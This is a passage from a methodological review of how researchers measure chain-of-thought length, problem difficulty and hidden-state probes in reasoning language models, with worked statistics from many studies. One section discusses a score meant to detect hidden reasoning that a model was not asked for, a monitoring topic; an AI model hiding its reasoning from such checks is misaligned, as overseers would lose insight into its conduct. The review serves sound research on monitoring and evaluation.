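
Deleting the failed branch helped in all four cases. In three of them, replacing it with a summary gave most of the same benefit, so the harm seems to come more from the long text of the failed attempt than from any mention of it. But all these CoTs had already gone wrong, so replacing any stretch of them with a fresh try might help. The team could have tested this by also deleting equally long stretches from branches that hadn't failed, but did not.

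### Where length can matter

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that accuracy varies with CoT length mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time. They drew 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models. On questions that a model got right more than 25% and up to 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when the CoT was about as long as the average correct one, and fell when it was much shorter or longer. On easier and harder questions, accuracy hardly changed with length.

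The line for easy questions is flat partly because Qwen3-8B solved 94% of its "easy" grade-school word problems on all 64 attempts, which left no errors on those problems for any property of the text to predict. The flat line is therefore weak evidence that length has no effect on easy questions. It does mean that any correlation between length and accuracy depends on how many questions in a test the model solves only some of the time, so two models can show different correlations on the same test just because the test is easier for one of them.

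### The path of the hidden states

When researchers want to measure some other property of reasoning, length becomes the nuisance. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, asked whether reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in how their hidden states move as they write, or only in how long they keep writing. They recorded the hidden state at a given layer after every tenth token. These vectors, taken as points in space, form a path. Its directness is

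*D* = distance from the first point to the last / total length of the path.

A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north is 7 units long and ends 5 units from its start, so its directness is 5/7 ≈ 0.71. A straight line scores 1 and a path that returns to its start scores 0.

Long paths tend to be less direct for purely geometric reasons. After *n* steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance from the start is about √*n* step lengths, so directness is about 1/√*n*. That gives 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. Since models write more on hard problems, their paths would look less direct on those problems even if nothing else changed.

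The team compared six reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. Each attempted 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability problems, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Success rates from 32 models provided an estimate of each problem's difficulty. The adjustment for length had four steps:

1. Average the directness *D* and the number of tokens *N* over a model's attempts at each problem.
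2. For each model and layer, fit the line *D* = β₀ + β₁ log *N* across the problems in one domain.
3. Take each problem's residual from this line.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty, which compares the order of the problems on the two measures and ignores the size of the gaps.

Before the adjustment, the median correlation for reasoning models on programming problems was −0.73, so harder problems had less direct paths. Afterwards it was +0.41. The table gives the adjusted medians for all three domains.

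| Domain | Reasoning models | Baseline models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups differ clearly only on programming. On satisfiability problems, the baselines show nearly the same pattern, so a positive correlation is not unique to models trained to reason.

The positive correlations apply to only a small part of the variation in directness. For QwQ-32B, the correlation on programming problems went from −0.704 to +0.411 after controlling for length. If these were ordinary linear correlations, a change this large would require length to account for at least 87% of the variation in directness, and the +0.411 would apply only to the remaining 13% or less. They are rank correlations, so this is a rough guide, but it explains why the shape of the fitted line matters so much.

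The researchers tried three other corrections. One used 1/√*N* in place of log *N* and ordered the models almost identically (a rank agreement of 0.96). This is a weak test because the two formulas are nearly interchangeable. They correlate at −0.99 for lengths spread evenly on a log scale from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. Fitting a line relating log *D* to log *N* gave a rank agreement of −0.003, and matching problems by length gave −0.62. The gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming remained under all four corrections, although its size varied, so it is more trustworthy than the figure for any single model.

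A second measure, the variability of the path's curvature, ranked the models more consistently, and the team proposes it as a more robust complement. But its median for reasoning models on programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections, so one correction nearly eliminated the effect.

Gjølbye and colleagues removed length from directness but not from difficulty, so their statistic is a semi-partial correlation, whereas Arthur's is a partial one. If length and difficulty correlated at 0.8, a semi-partial correlation of 0.41 would correspond to a partial correlation of 0.68. This difference in method can't explain the gap on programming, because a baseline figure near zero would be near zero with either statistic. But it could hide a difference on satisfiability if length follows difficulty more closely in one group of models than in the other.

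The adjusted figure is harder to interpret. Difficulty makes the model write more, so length is at least partly a mediator between difficulty and directness. The raw −0.73 correctly describes what happens on harder problems, where the text is longer and the path less direct. The adjusted +0.41 describes hard and easy problems on which the model wrote the same amount, which are unusual cases. When an easy problem has a CoT as long as a hard one's, the extra length may come from repeated checking, which could bring the hidden states back to where they were. Hard problems would then look more direct in the comparison even if difficulty had no effect of its own. The team presents its result as an association without a known mechanism, and the adjustment can't support a stronger claim.

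### A score for hidden reasoning

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, tried to detect reasoning that nobody had asked for. They gave each question to a model with three prompts. One requested step-by-step reasoning, one demanded only the answer, and a neutral one did neither. They recorded six features of each response:

- the time taken per token
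- the model's average uncertainty about the next token (its entropy)
- the trend in that uncertainty over the response
- how often the model gave the same answer to a paraphrased question
- the accuracy lost when an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog preceded the question
- the accuracy lost when the researchers suppressed the hidden states of the most influential steps, compared with other steps

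After standardising the features, they calculated the Hidden CoT Detection Score (HCDS) for each question:

HCDS = distance from neutral to answer-only − distance from neutral to step-by-step.

If the neutral response is 3.0 units from the answer-only response and 1.5 from the step-by-step one, the score is +1.5. A positive score means the neutral response looks more like step-by-step reasoning.

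Qwen3-4B Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, did not follow the instruction to give only an answer and wrote 575 tokens on average in a separate test. The team therefore inserted a pre-written, finished thought so that the model would go straight to its answer. When they did this only for the answer-only prompt, the score failed an obvious check, because questions like "What is 8 × 6?" scored twice as high as word problems that take several steps. They corrected the design by inserting the same text after the neutral prompt, then adjusted every feature for the logarithm of the response's length.

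| Task (Qwen3-4B Thinking) | First design | Repaired design | Repaired and adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | +1.02 | +2.37 | +1.87 |
| Single-step arithmetic | +2.15 | +1.17 | +0.39 |
| Factual questions | +2.13 | +1.90 | +0.13 |

The repair put word problems above arithmetic, but factual questions such as the number of US states still scored nearly as high as word problems. Only the length adjustment brought both control tasks close to zero. For the non-reasoning version of the model, though, the same adjustment raised the arithmetic score from +0.14 to +0.58.

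Each figure comes from just 50 questions. The adjusted score for arithmetic is not significantly above zero, but its *p*-value of 0.179 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +1.0, so the true score could be substantial. The researchers also standardised the features separately for each task, so a score of +1 on one task may not be the same size as +1 on another.

A more basic problem is that the answer-only and step-by-step responses hardly overlap in length. The median answer-only response to a word problem had 6 tokens, while the step-by-step responses averaged 683 tokens even in the shortest third. A line fitted to length therefore mostly connects two separate clusters, and adjusting for length removes the average difference between them, whatever its cause. There are also no responses of intermediate length to show whether a straight line was appropriate.

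The adjustment also doesn't correct for differences in spread. If tokens vary independently, an average over 6 tokens is about 13 times as noisy as an average over 1,000. Answer-only responses could therefore lie further from the neutral ones just because their entropy figures are more scattered. This could explain why the trend in entropy contributed most to the adjusted score for word problems, although its average was almost the same for all three prompts. A real similarity between the neutral and step-by-step responses to each question could also explain it, and the published averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Neither are the low scores on the control tasks, since a neutral response to "8 × 6" is probably short as well.

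The score also measures less than its name suggests. On a second set of questions, the neutral prompt produced a median of 1,012 tokens. A model that writes that much before answering will resemble one that reasons step by step, even if it does no hidden reasoning. Singh and colleagues accept that the score doesn't prove hidden reasoning, and they warn that adjusting for length may remove real signal. If a neutral prompt led the model to reason and therefore write more, length would be a mediator. They conclude that researchers would have to change the length directly to find out whether it is a mediator or a confounder.

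### Residualising, matching and setting the length

| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Residualising | Each case with the value predicted for its length | Depends on the shape of the fitted line, and extrapolates where lengths don't overlap |
| Matching | Cases of similar length | Discards cases without a match, and those that remain may be unusual |
| Setting the length | The same problem at different lengths | The method of changing the length may change other things |

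Matching needs no formula for the effect of length, and it shows a lack of overlap that residualising hides. Singh and colleagues report a "length-matched" analysis, but they only divided the questions into thirds by the length of the step-by-step response. The answer-only responses were still far shorter in every third. If they had tried to match responses across the prompts, they would have found almost no pairs. Neither matching nor residualising can show whether length is a mediator or a confounder.

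The relationship between CoT length and accuracy can look different when length is deliberately changed than when it is only observed. Feng and colleagues found that a model's longer attempts at a question tended to be less accurate. Yet when Arthur switched GPT-OSS-20B from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on the hardest third of the items rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. These findings are compatible because a long CoT at a fixed setting is often a sign that the attempt is going badly, while a higher setting lets the model write more on every attempt.

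The benefit of letting a model reason for longer depends on the task and the model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes an experiment that capped the length of reasoning on questions about what characters in a story believe. On one test, the smaller of two Qwen models did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens and the larger with 2,000. On another test, the larger model did best with 1,000.

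Changing length through training is more likely to change other features of the text too. He et al. rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct but short answers. Its CoTs shrank at first and then grew again, mainly because the wrong ones became longer. When they rewarded length instead, the CoTs grew, but the later growth came with more repetition. Comparing such models with the original would test the effect of repetition as much as that of longer reasoning. A token cap has a similar problem, because it may cut the model off in the middle of a calculation. Researchers therefore need to read some of the shortened texts to see what else changed.

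For a measure like directness, a simpler option is to measure the same amount of text from each CoT, for example the first 500 tokens of every CoT that is at least that long. Every path then has the same number of steps, which removes the geometric effect of length without fitting a line. The result applies only to the start of the reasoning and leaves out problems that the model solves in fewer tokens. Whichever method they choose, researchers should follow Gjølbye and colleagues' advice to report the raw figure beside the adjusted one and to check how much the adjusted measure still depends on length.

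## Controlling for the difficulty of the problem

A signal measured early in an attempt may predict success only because it reflects how easy the problem is. Such a signal can predict well across many problems without containing any information about how a particular attempt is going.

### Early signals of success

Several studies report that a model's hidden states predict the outcome of an attempt long before the answer appears. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B make one attempt at each of 1,500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined the length of the text with the model's uncertainty about the next token, reached 0.59. David concludes that an internal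 self-assessment of success emerges within a few tokens. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) claims that hidden states partway through a passage of reasoning also predict whether the intermediate answer at its end will be correct.

The hidden states at the first four tokens can draw on the whole question, even though four tokens are only enough for an opening such as "Okay, so I". Half of David's problems came from the two easiest levels of the benchmark and half from the two hardest. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so about 73% of its correct answers were to easy problems and 82% of its wrong answers were to hard ones. A score that only recorded whether a problem was easy or hard would therefore correctly order 0.73 × 0.82 = 60% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and tie on another 35%. With ties counted as half, its AUROC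 would be about 0.77.

David also tested the probe on each half separately, and it scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. But each half still contained 750 different problems from two levels, so the probe could still have scored better by detecting which problems were harder.

### Splitting AUROC by pairs

AUROC is a proportion of pairs, so it can be split according to whether the two attempts in a pair are at the same problem. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks. A model attempted each task ten times, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Suppose a score is simply the task's success rate, 0.9 for every attempt at the first and 0.1 for every attempt at the second. The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs:

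- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task (9 × 1 + 1 × 9). Their scores are equal, so these pairs count as 9.
- In 81 pairs, a success on the easy task meets a failure on the hard one (9 × 9), and the order is right.
- In 1 pair, a success on the hard task meets a failure on the easy one, and the order is wrong.

The AUROC is (9 + 81) / 100 = 0.90, although the score can't distinguish any two attempts at the same task.

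Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, states the general rule. Let λ be the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. Adding up the correctly ranked pairs in each group and dividing by the total gives

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

A hypothetical probe ranks pairs of attempts at the same problem no better than chance (0.50) but ranks pairs from different problems well (0.90). If 5% of the pairs are from the same problem, its pooled AUROC is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.88. Perfect ranking within problems would raise this only to 0.905 if ranking between problems stayed at 0.90.

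In real data λ is usually even smaller. With 100 equally hard problems it is 1%, and it shrinks as researchers add problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's certainty about its next tokens predicts correct answers, using five models and three mathematics and science benchmarks. On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. One measure of certainty had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as for pairs from different questions.

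When a model attempts each problem only once, as in David's study, there are no same-problem pairs, so λ is zero and the pooled AUROC equals the between-problem AUROC. A real sign that an attempt is going well could contribute to this AUROC, because it would help rank attempts at different problems. But difficulty could account for all of it, and the data contain no comparison that would show whether it does.

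Researchers can control for difficulty in two ways. They can collect many attempts at each problem and calculate the within-problem AUROC directly. If they have only one attempt per problem, they can build a question-only baseline, a predictor that uses only what is known before the model starts to write, and test whether the early signal improves on it. A question-only baseline has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it gives every attempt at a problem the same score.

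### Scores that ignore the attempt

Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct. Each attempt's score was the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. The data were 192,315 public answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt had succeeded. The scores reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in papers on probes. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions that a Llama model had answered 256 times each.

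These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with the published range, because they depend on how much the problems in a dataset differ in difficulty. If all the problems were equally hard, a difficulty score would do no better than chance. The result shows that a pooled figure of 0.87 can arise without any information from the attempt, but it doesn't show that the published figures arose this way.

The closer test reconstructs David's probe. Bulut used a public set of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and ran a compressed copy of the model over the existing text to recover the hidden states. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then applied the same probe to all attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. Its average within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). This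 average gives more weight to problems with more failures. Weighting by the number of pairs instead gives 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562). The probe was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

The reconstruction matches David's result at four tokens but not afterwards. David's probe stayed around 0.8 until well past 100 tokens, while the reconstruction's pooled AUROC fell to 0.59 by token 16 and to about 0.55 from token 32. But the data were quite different: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed on about 7% of its attempts, compared with a failure rate of about 41% in David's study, where the mix of very easy and very hard problems would also make difficulty easier to detect. So Bulut's result is good evidence about what such a probe detects at four tokens, but weaker evidence about David's later figures.

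A probe trained on many problems may also fail to learn signs of success within a problem, because it can score well by detecting how difficult each problem is. Bulut checked this afterwards by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe. That probe was at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. With shuffled labels, the best score was at most 0.76, so these three results are unlikely to be luck. However, the three problems contained just 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

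The same problem affects attempts to predict when a model will state something false. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that earlier papers overstated how much models' internal states reveal about what the models know, because part of the reported performance came from cues in the question.

### A test with no detected gain

Bulut also ran a pre-registered test, committing to a written analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted 89 MATH problems. Bulut had selected these problems for a separate restart experiment because the models sometimes solve such problems. The question-only baseline contained the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts from the problem's text and the model's name. The early signals were 15 summaries of the first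 512 tokens, such as the model's average uncertainty and how far its hidden state moved from one token to the next.

Bulut held out 17 problems for a single final test. Adding the early signals raised the baseline's AUROC on them from 0.83 to 0.85, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.054 to +0.167). Bulut had decided in advance to count a gain only if the interval excluded zero, so this increase did not count. On a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch with 4,096 tokens, adding the early signals lowered the AUROC by 0.090, and that interval also included zero.

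The early signals could still be useful. At the upper end of the interval, they would raise the AUROC from 0.83 to almost 1, so the data are compatible with a large improvement as well as a small loss. The test had only 33 runs. For the 16 by Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked every pair correctly, so the early signals could not improve on it. For the 17 by Ministral-3, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but with so few runs this could easily be chance. A larger model, or a probe on the full hidden states instead of 15 summaries, might also give a different result. Bulut accepts all this and treats the within-problem comparison as the stronger evidence.

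To support the claim that a signal adds nothing important, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest gain that would matter and check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, did this for predictors that read the text of a coding agent's work and flag attempts likely to fail. They set the margin at 0.02 in either direction. A baseline using the task's difficulty and the model's identity scored 0.929. Adding one of the predictors changed this by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000, and all 18 versions they tried passed the test. The conclusion covers only those predictors, most of which used simple word frequencies, so a better method of analysing the same text might still improve on the baseline.

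### Two answers to the same question

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found an early signal that does distinguish attempts at the same question. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a small looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model answered each question four times. The questions were logic puzzles in which it had to judge from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states from the question and the first 48 tokens of the response, leaving out responses that had already stated an answer by then.

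On a first set of questions, the probe predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its tokens gave 0.515. Difficulty explained part of the probe's result, since prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder questions and fixed a stricter analysis in advance. The baseline now included six facts about each question, including the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

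| Predictor (second set of questions) | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Both | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. Even this result depended on how the software happened to divide the questions into groups for fitting. Of 31 such divisions, 16 gave an interval that excluded zero.

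Kirin then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. In 73 pairs from 43 questions that were not used in training, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so 52% of the time. This is compatible with the result of the comparison across questions, which included only 59 incorrect answers and so does not rule out a gain of 0.1. The hidden states and the baseline also did better together than either did alone, which suggests that they contain partly different information.

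Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference from Bulut's result, because Kirin's interval starts at 0.64 and Bulut's intervals end at 0.53 or 0.56, depending on the weighting. One likely reason for the difference is that the logic model often fails by rushing. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer came earlier in the text than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, but it fits Bulut's finding that failed attempts were very short in two of the three problems with a strong signal. Both studies may have detected the same behaviour, which would be common on the logic puzzles and rare in the mathematics data.

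The two studies also looked at different stages of an attempt. Kirin capped every answer at 448 tokens, so the first 48 were at least a tenth of each answer. The limit in Bulut's data was about 32,000 tokens, so even token 512, the latest point tested, could be close to the start. The looped design is a less likely reason, because a simple classifier based on the words in the same text did about as well as the probe on the 73 pairs.

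It is also unclear how far Kirin's result extends. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 same-problem pairs on grade-school mathematics problems, and 57% of 102 pairs on a sister model. The intervals for both figures include chance, but also accuracies that would indicate a moderate signal.

### Four ways to measure difficulty

A question-only baseline is only as good as its measure of difficulty.

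| Measure | Where it comes from | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | Levels set by experts, or people's results | Differences within a level, and problems that are hard for people but not for the model |
| Pass rate | The share of attempts that succeed | Differences in difficulty that a few attempts fail to reveal |
| Item-response model | The results of many models on many problems | Problems that suit one model unusually well or badly |
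| Probe before generation | Hidden states at the end of the question | Difficulty that the probe fails to read |

Human difficulty labels can't depend on the model's attempt, but they may measure how hard a problem is for people rather than for the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on hidden states from before the first written token predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. The two kinds of difficulty diverged further as the model reasoned more. A baseline built on human labels can therefore fail to account for much of the difficulty for the model, and an early signal that reflects this remaining difficulty could be mistaken for information about the attempt.

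*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) also found that probes recover human difficulty ratings better than they recover ratings based on models' results, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.58 respectively. It suggests noise in the models' results as one explanation. But the human ratings were for competition problems and the model-based ratings were for grade-school problems, so the difference in correlation may be due to the problems instead.

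Pass rates measure difficulty for the model being studied, but estimating them takes many attempts. If a model solves a problem half of the time, four attempts have a one in eight chance of all succeeding or all failing, which would make the problem look trivial or impossible. Controlling for such a noisy estimate removes only part of the effect of difficulty. A pass rate also holds only under the limits used to measure it. In one of Kirin's tests on grade-school mathematics, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct.

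Leaving out the attempt under test, as Bulut did, prevents its own result from affecting its score, but distorts comparisons between attempts at the same problem. If 6 out of 10 attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets a score of 5/9 from the others, and each failed attempt gets 6/9. Every failure then ranks above every success, so the within-problem AUROC is 0 whatever the model did. Researchers who use this score as a baseline should compare the AUROC of a within-problem signal with 0.5 rather than with the baseline's AUROC.

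Item-response models, which come from educational testing, use a record of which language models solved which problems to estimate an ability θ for each language model and a difficulty *b* for each problem. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success is σ(θ − *b*), where σ is the logistic function, as in a linear probe. A language model with an ability of 1 solves a problem of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. The method makes good use of sparse data, since every language model's result contributes to the estimate for each problem. But it assumes that the same problems are hard for all language models. In a set of coding tasks with repeated attempts, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 42% to differences between runs and 4.6% to a particular model's strengths on particular tasks, so the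 assumption did little harm there.

Such a model can reach a high AUROC without measuring difficulty well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gave every task the same difficulty and still got 0.715, because the estimates of ability alone separate strong models from weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806.

A pre-generation probe reads the model's hidden states after it has processed the question and before it writes anything. The probe can pick up features that text counts miss, and once trained it needs no further attempts at the problem. Bulut regards it as a stronger baseline than the one in the pre-registered test. When Kirin added the hidden state at the end of the question to the baseline, the first 48 tokens still contributed 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). But these probes correlate only weakly with success rates,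 which shows that they miss much of what makes a problem hard for a model, so the remaining gain may still partly reflect difficulty.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A within-problem comparison needs no measure of difficulty, but it needs problems with both correct and incorrect attempts. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, four attempts will include a failure in about a third of cases (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%), and ten attempts in about two thirds. The result applies only to problems that the model sometimes, but not always, solves. This restriction also affects comparisons of a signal's strength within and between questions. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both outcomes, their best certainty measure's score for ranking questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its within-question AUROC was 0.615, so the choice of questions explained part of the gap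 between 0.740 and 0.615.

The attempts should also come from the same model with the same settings. Shi and Assunção had one attempt per model at each coding task, so their within-task pairs compared different models. A score based only on which model made the attempt reached 0.72 on these pairs, while their text-based predictors reached 0.60 to 0.61. When the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the predictors ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. They had apparently learned to recognise the models, although they were not given the models' identities. Differences in settings such as temperature could distort a predictor's scores in the same way.

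### Choosing the comparison that fits the use

A signal that reveals only a problem's difficulty is still useful for deciding how to allocate computation. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to generate for each question. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking the most common one, this used 82% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy only from 78.7% to 78.4%.

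Choosing between several answers to one question requires a within-problem signal. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of obtaining a model's confidence in an answer. Asking the model to rate its answer 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated scores, meaning those closest to the actual success rates, but these scores correctly ranked only 52.2% of pairs of answers to the same question. The probability that the model assigned to the rating "1" ranked 62.3% correctly and was the most useful of the four for weighting votes between answers.

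Stopping a failing attempt early requires a much stronger within-task signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts at coding tasks under a fixed token budget and found that stopping early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In one collection of attempts, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, when fewer than half were still running. In another, it stayed at chance, although the pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

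## Checking whether the signal needs access to the model's internals

A probe on hidden states can outperform a difficulty baseline and still give researchers only information that they could have got more easily from the input, the text the model wrote, or the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. Anyone who claims that a model "knows more than it shows" has to compare the probe with all three of these sources.

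No probe can outperform every possible reader of the text. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a capable enough reader who also knew the model's weights could work out whatever the probe detects. Saying that a signal needs access to the internals therefore means that it goes beyond what a particular reader extracted from the text, and the claim is stronger when that reader is more capable.

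### Control tasks and conditional probing

Early critics of probes worried instead that a probe might learn the task by itself, with little help from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was a probe that predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

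| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

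*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks hardly resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's label.

A control task also can't show whether the property was obvious from the input. Suppose a probe detects questions about chemistry with 98% accuracy and scores 50% on random labels. Its selectivity is 48 percentage points, but a search for chemical terms might have reached 98% too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". Even when that is true, the input text alone may be enough to detect the property.

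Researchers can design a control for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a CoT will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. States from early in the CoT succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they detect more than position.

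To find out whether hidden states add anything to a baseline, researchers can use conditional probing. *Conditional probing* (2021) contrasts it with the simpler practice of subtracting one score from another. If *B* is the baseline, such as the words of the question, and *H* is the hidden state, then

- baselined probing = performance(*H*) − performance(*B*)
- conditional probing = performance(*B* and *H* together) − performance(*B*)

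Suppose questions fall into four equally common types, so identifying a type takes 2 bits, and the words reveal 1 of them. If the hidden states reveal only the other bit, baselined probing subtracts the words' 1 bit from the hidden states' 1 bit and gives 0, even though the two together identify the type. Conditional probing subtracts the words' 1 bit from the 2 bits that the words and hidden states reveal together, and gives 1 bit. If the hidden states reveal the same bit as the words, both methods give 0. Conditional probing applies incremental prediction to hidden states.

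Recent studies that make such comparisons often find small gains from using the model's internals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a baseline built from the models' outputs. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC for detecting errors rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, which left little room for improvement. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for correct answers with features of the prompt. The probe was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the prompt features, and on obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. These differences were within the noise.

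### From the answer to the output scores to the probe

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much of a model's apparent hidden knowledge is available without a probe. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single edit that made them invalid, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers contained no information about validity.

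Before answering, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. If it has to choose between YES and NO, it picks the one with the higher score, so it answers YES when the margin (the YES score minus the NO score) is above zero. Suppose the margins are 4.1 and 3.5 for two valid conclusions and 2.6 and 1.9 for two invalid ones. All four are positive, so the model answers YES each time. But the valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so a cut-off of 3 would classify all four correctly.

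Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.887, but all were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted a new cut-off on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. With a cut-off of about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The median margin worked equally well as a cut-off, but using it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

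A linear probe on the hidden states, also tested on structures not seen in training, reached an AUROC of 0.964. Word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759. The output scores therefore capture most of the signal that the probe does, and much more than word overlap does.

The researchers also trained a stricter baseline than word overlap, a probe on hidden states from prompts without the premises, where nobody could tell whether the conclusion followed. It reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises. Many of the edited conclusions were probably implausible on their own, since 527 of the 600 edits reversed a statement from positive to negative or vice versa. When an edit only swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises scored 0.915. Qwen3-0.6B seems to compare conclusions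 with premises, but the headline figure of 0.964 partly reflects plausibility, and the margin's 0.887 may too.

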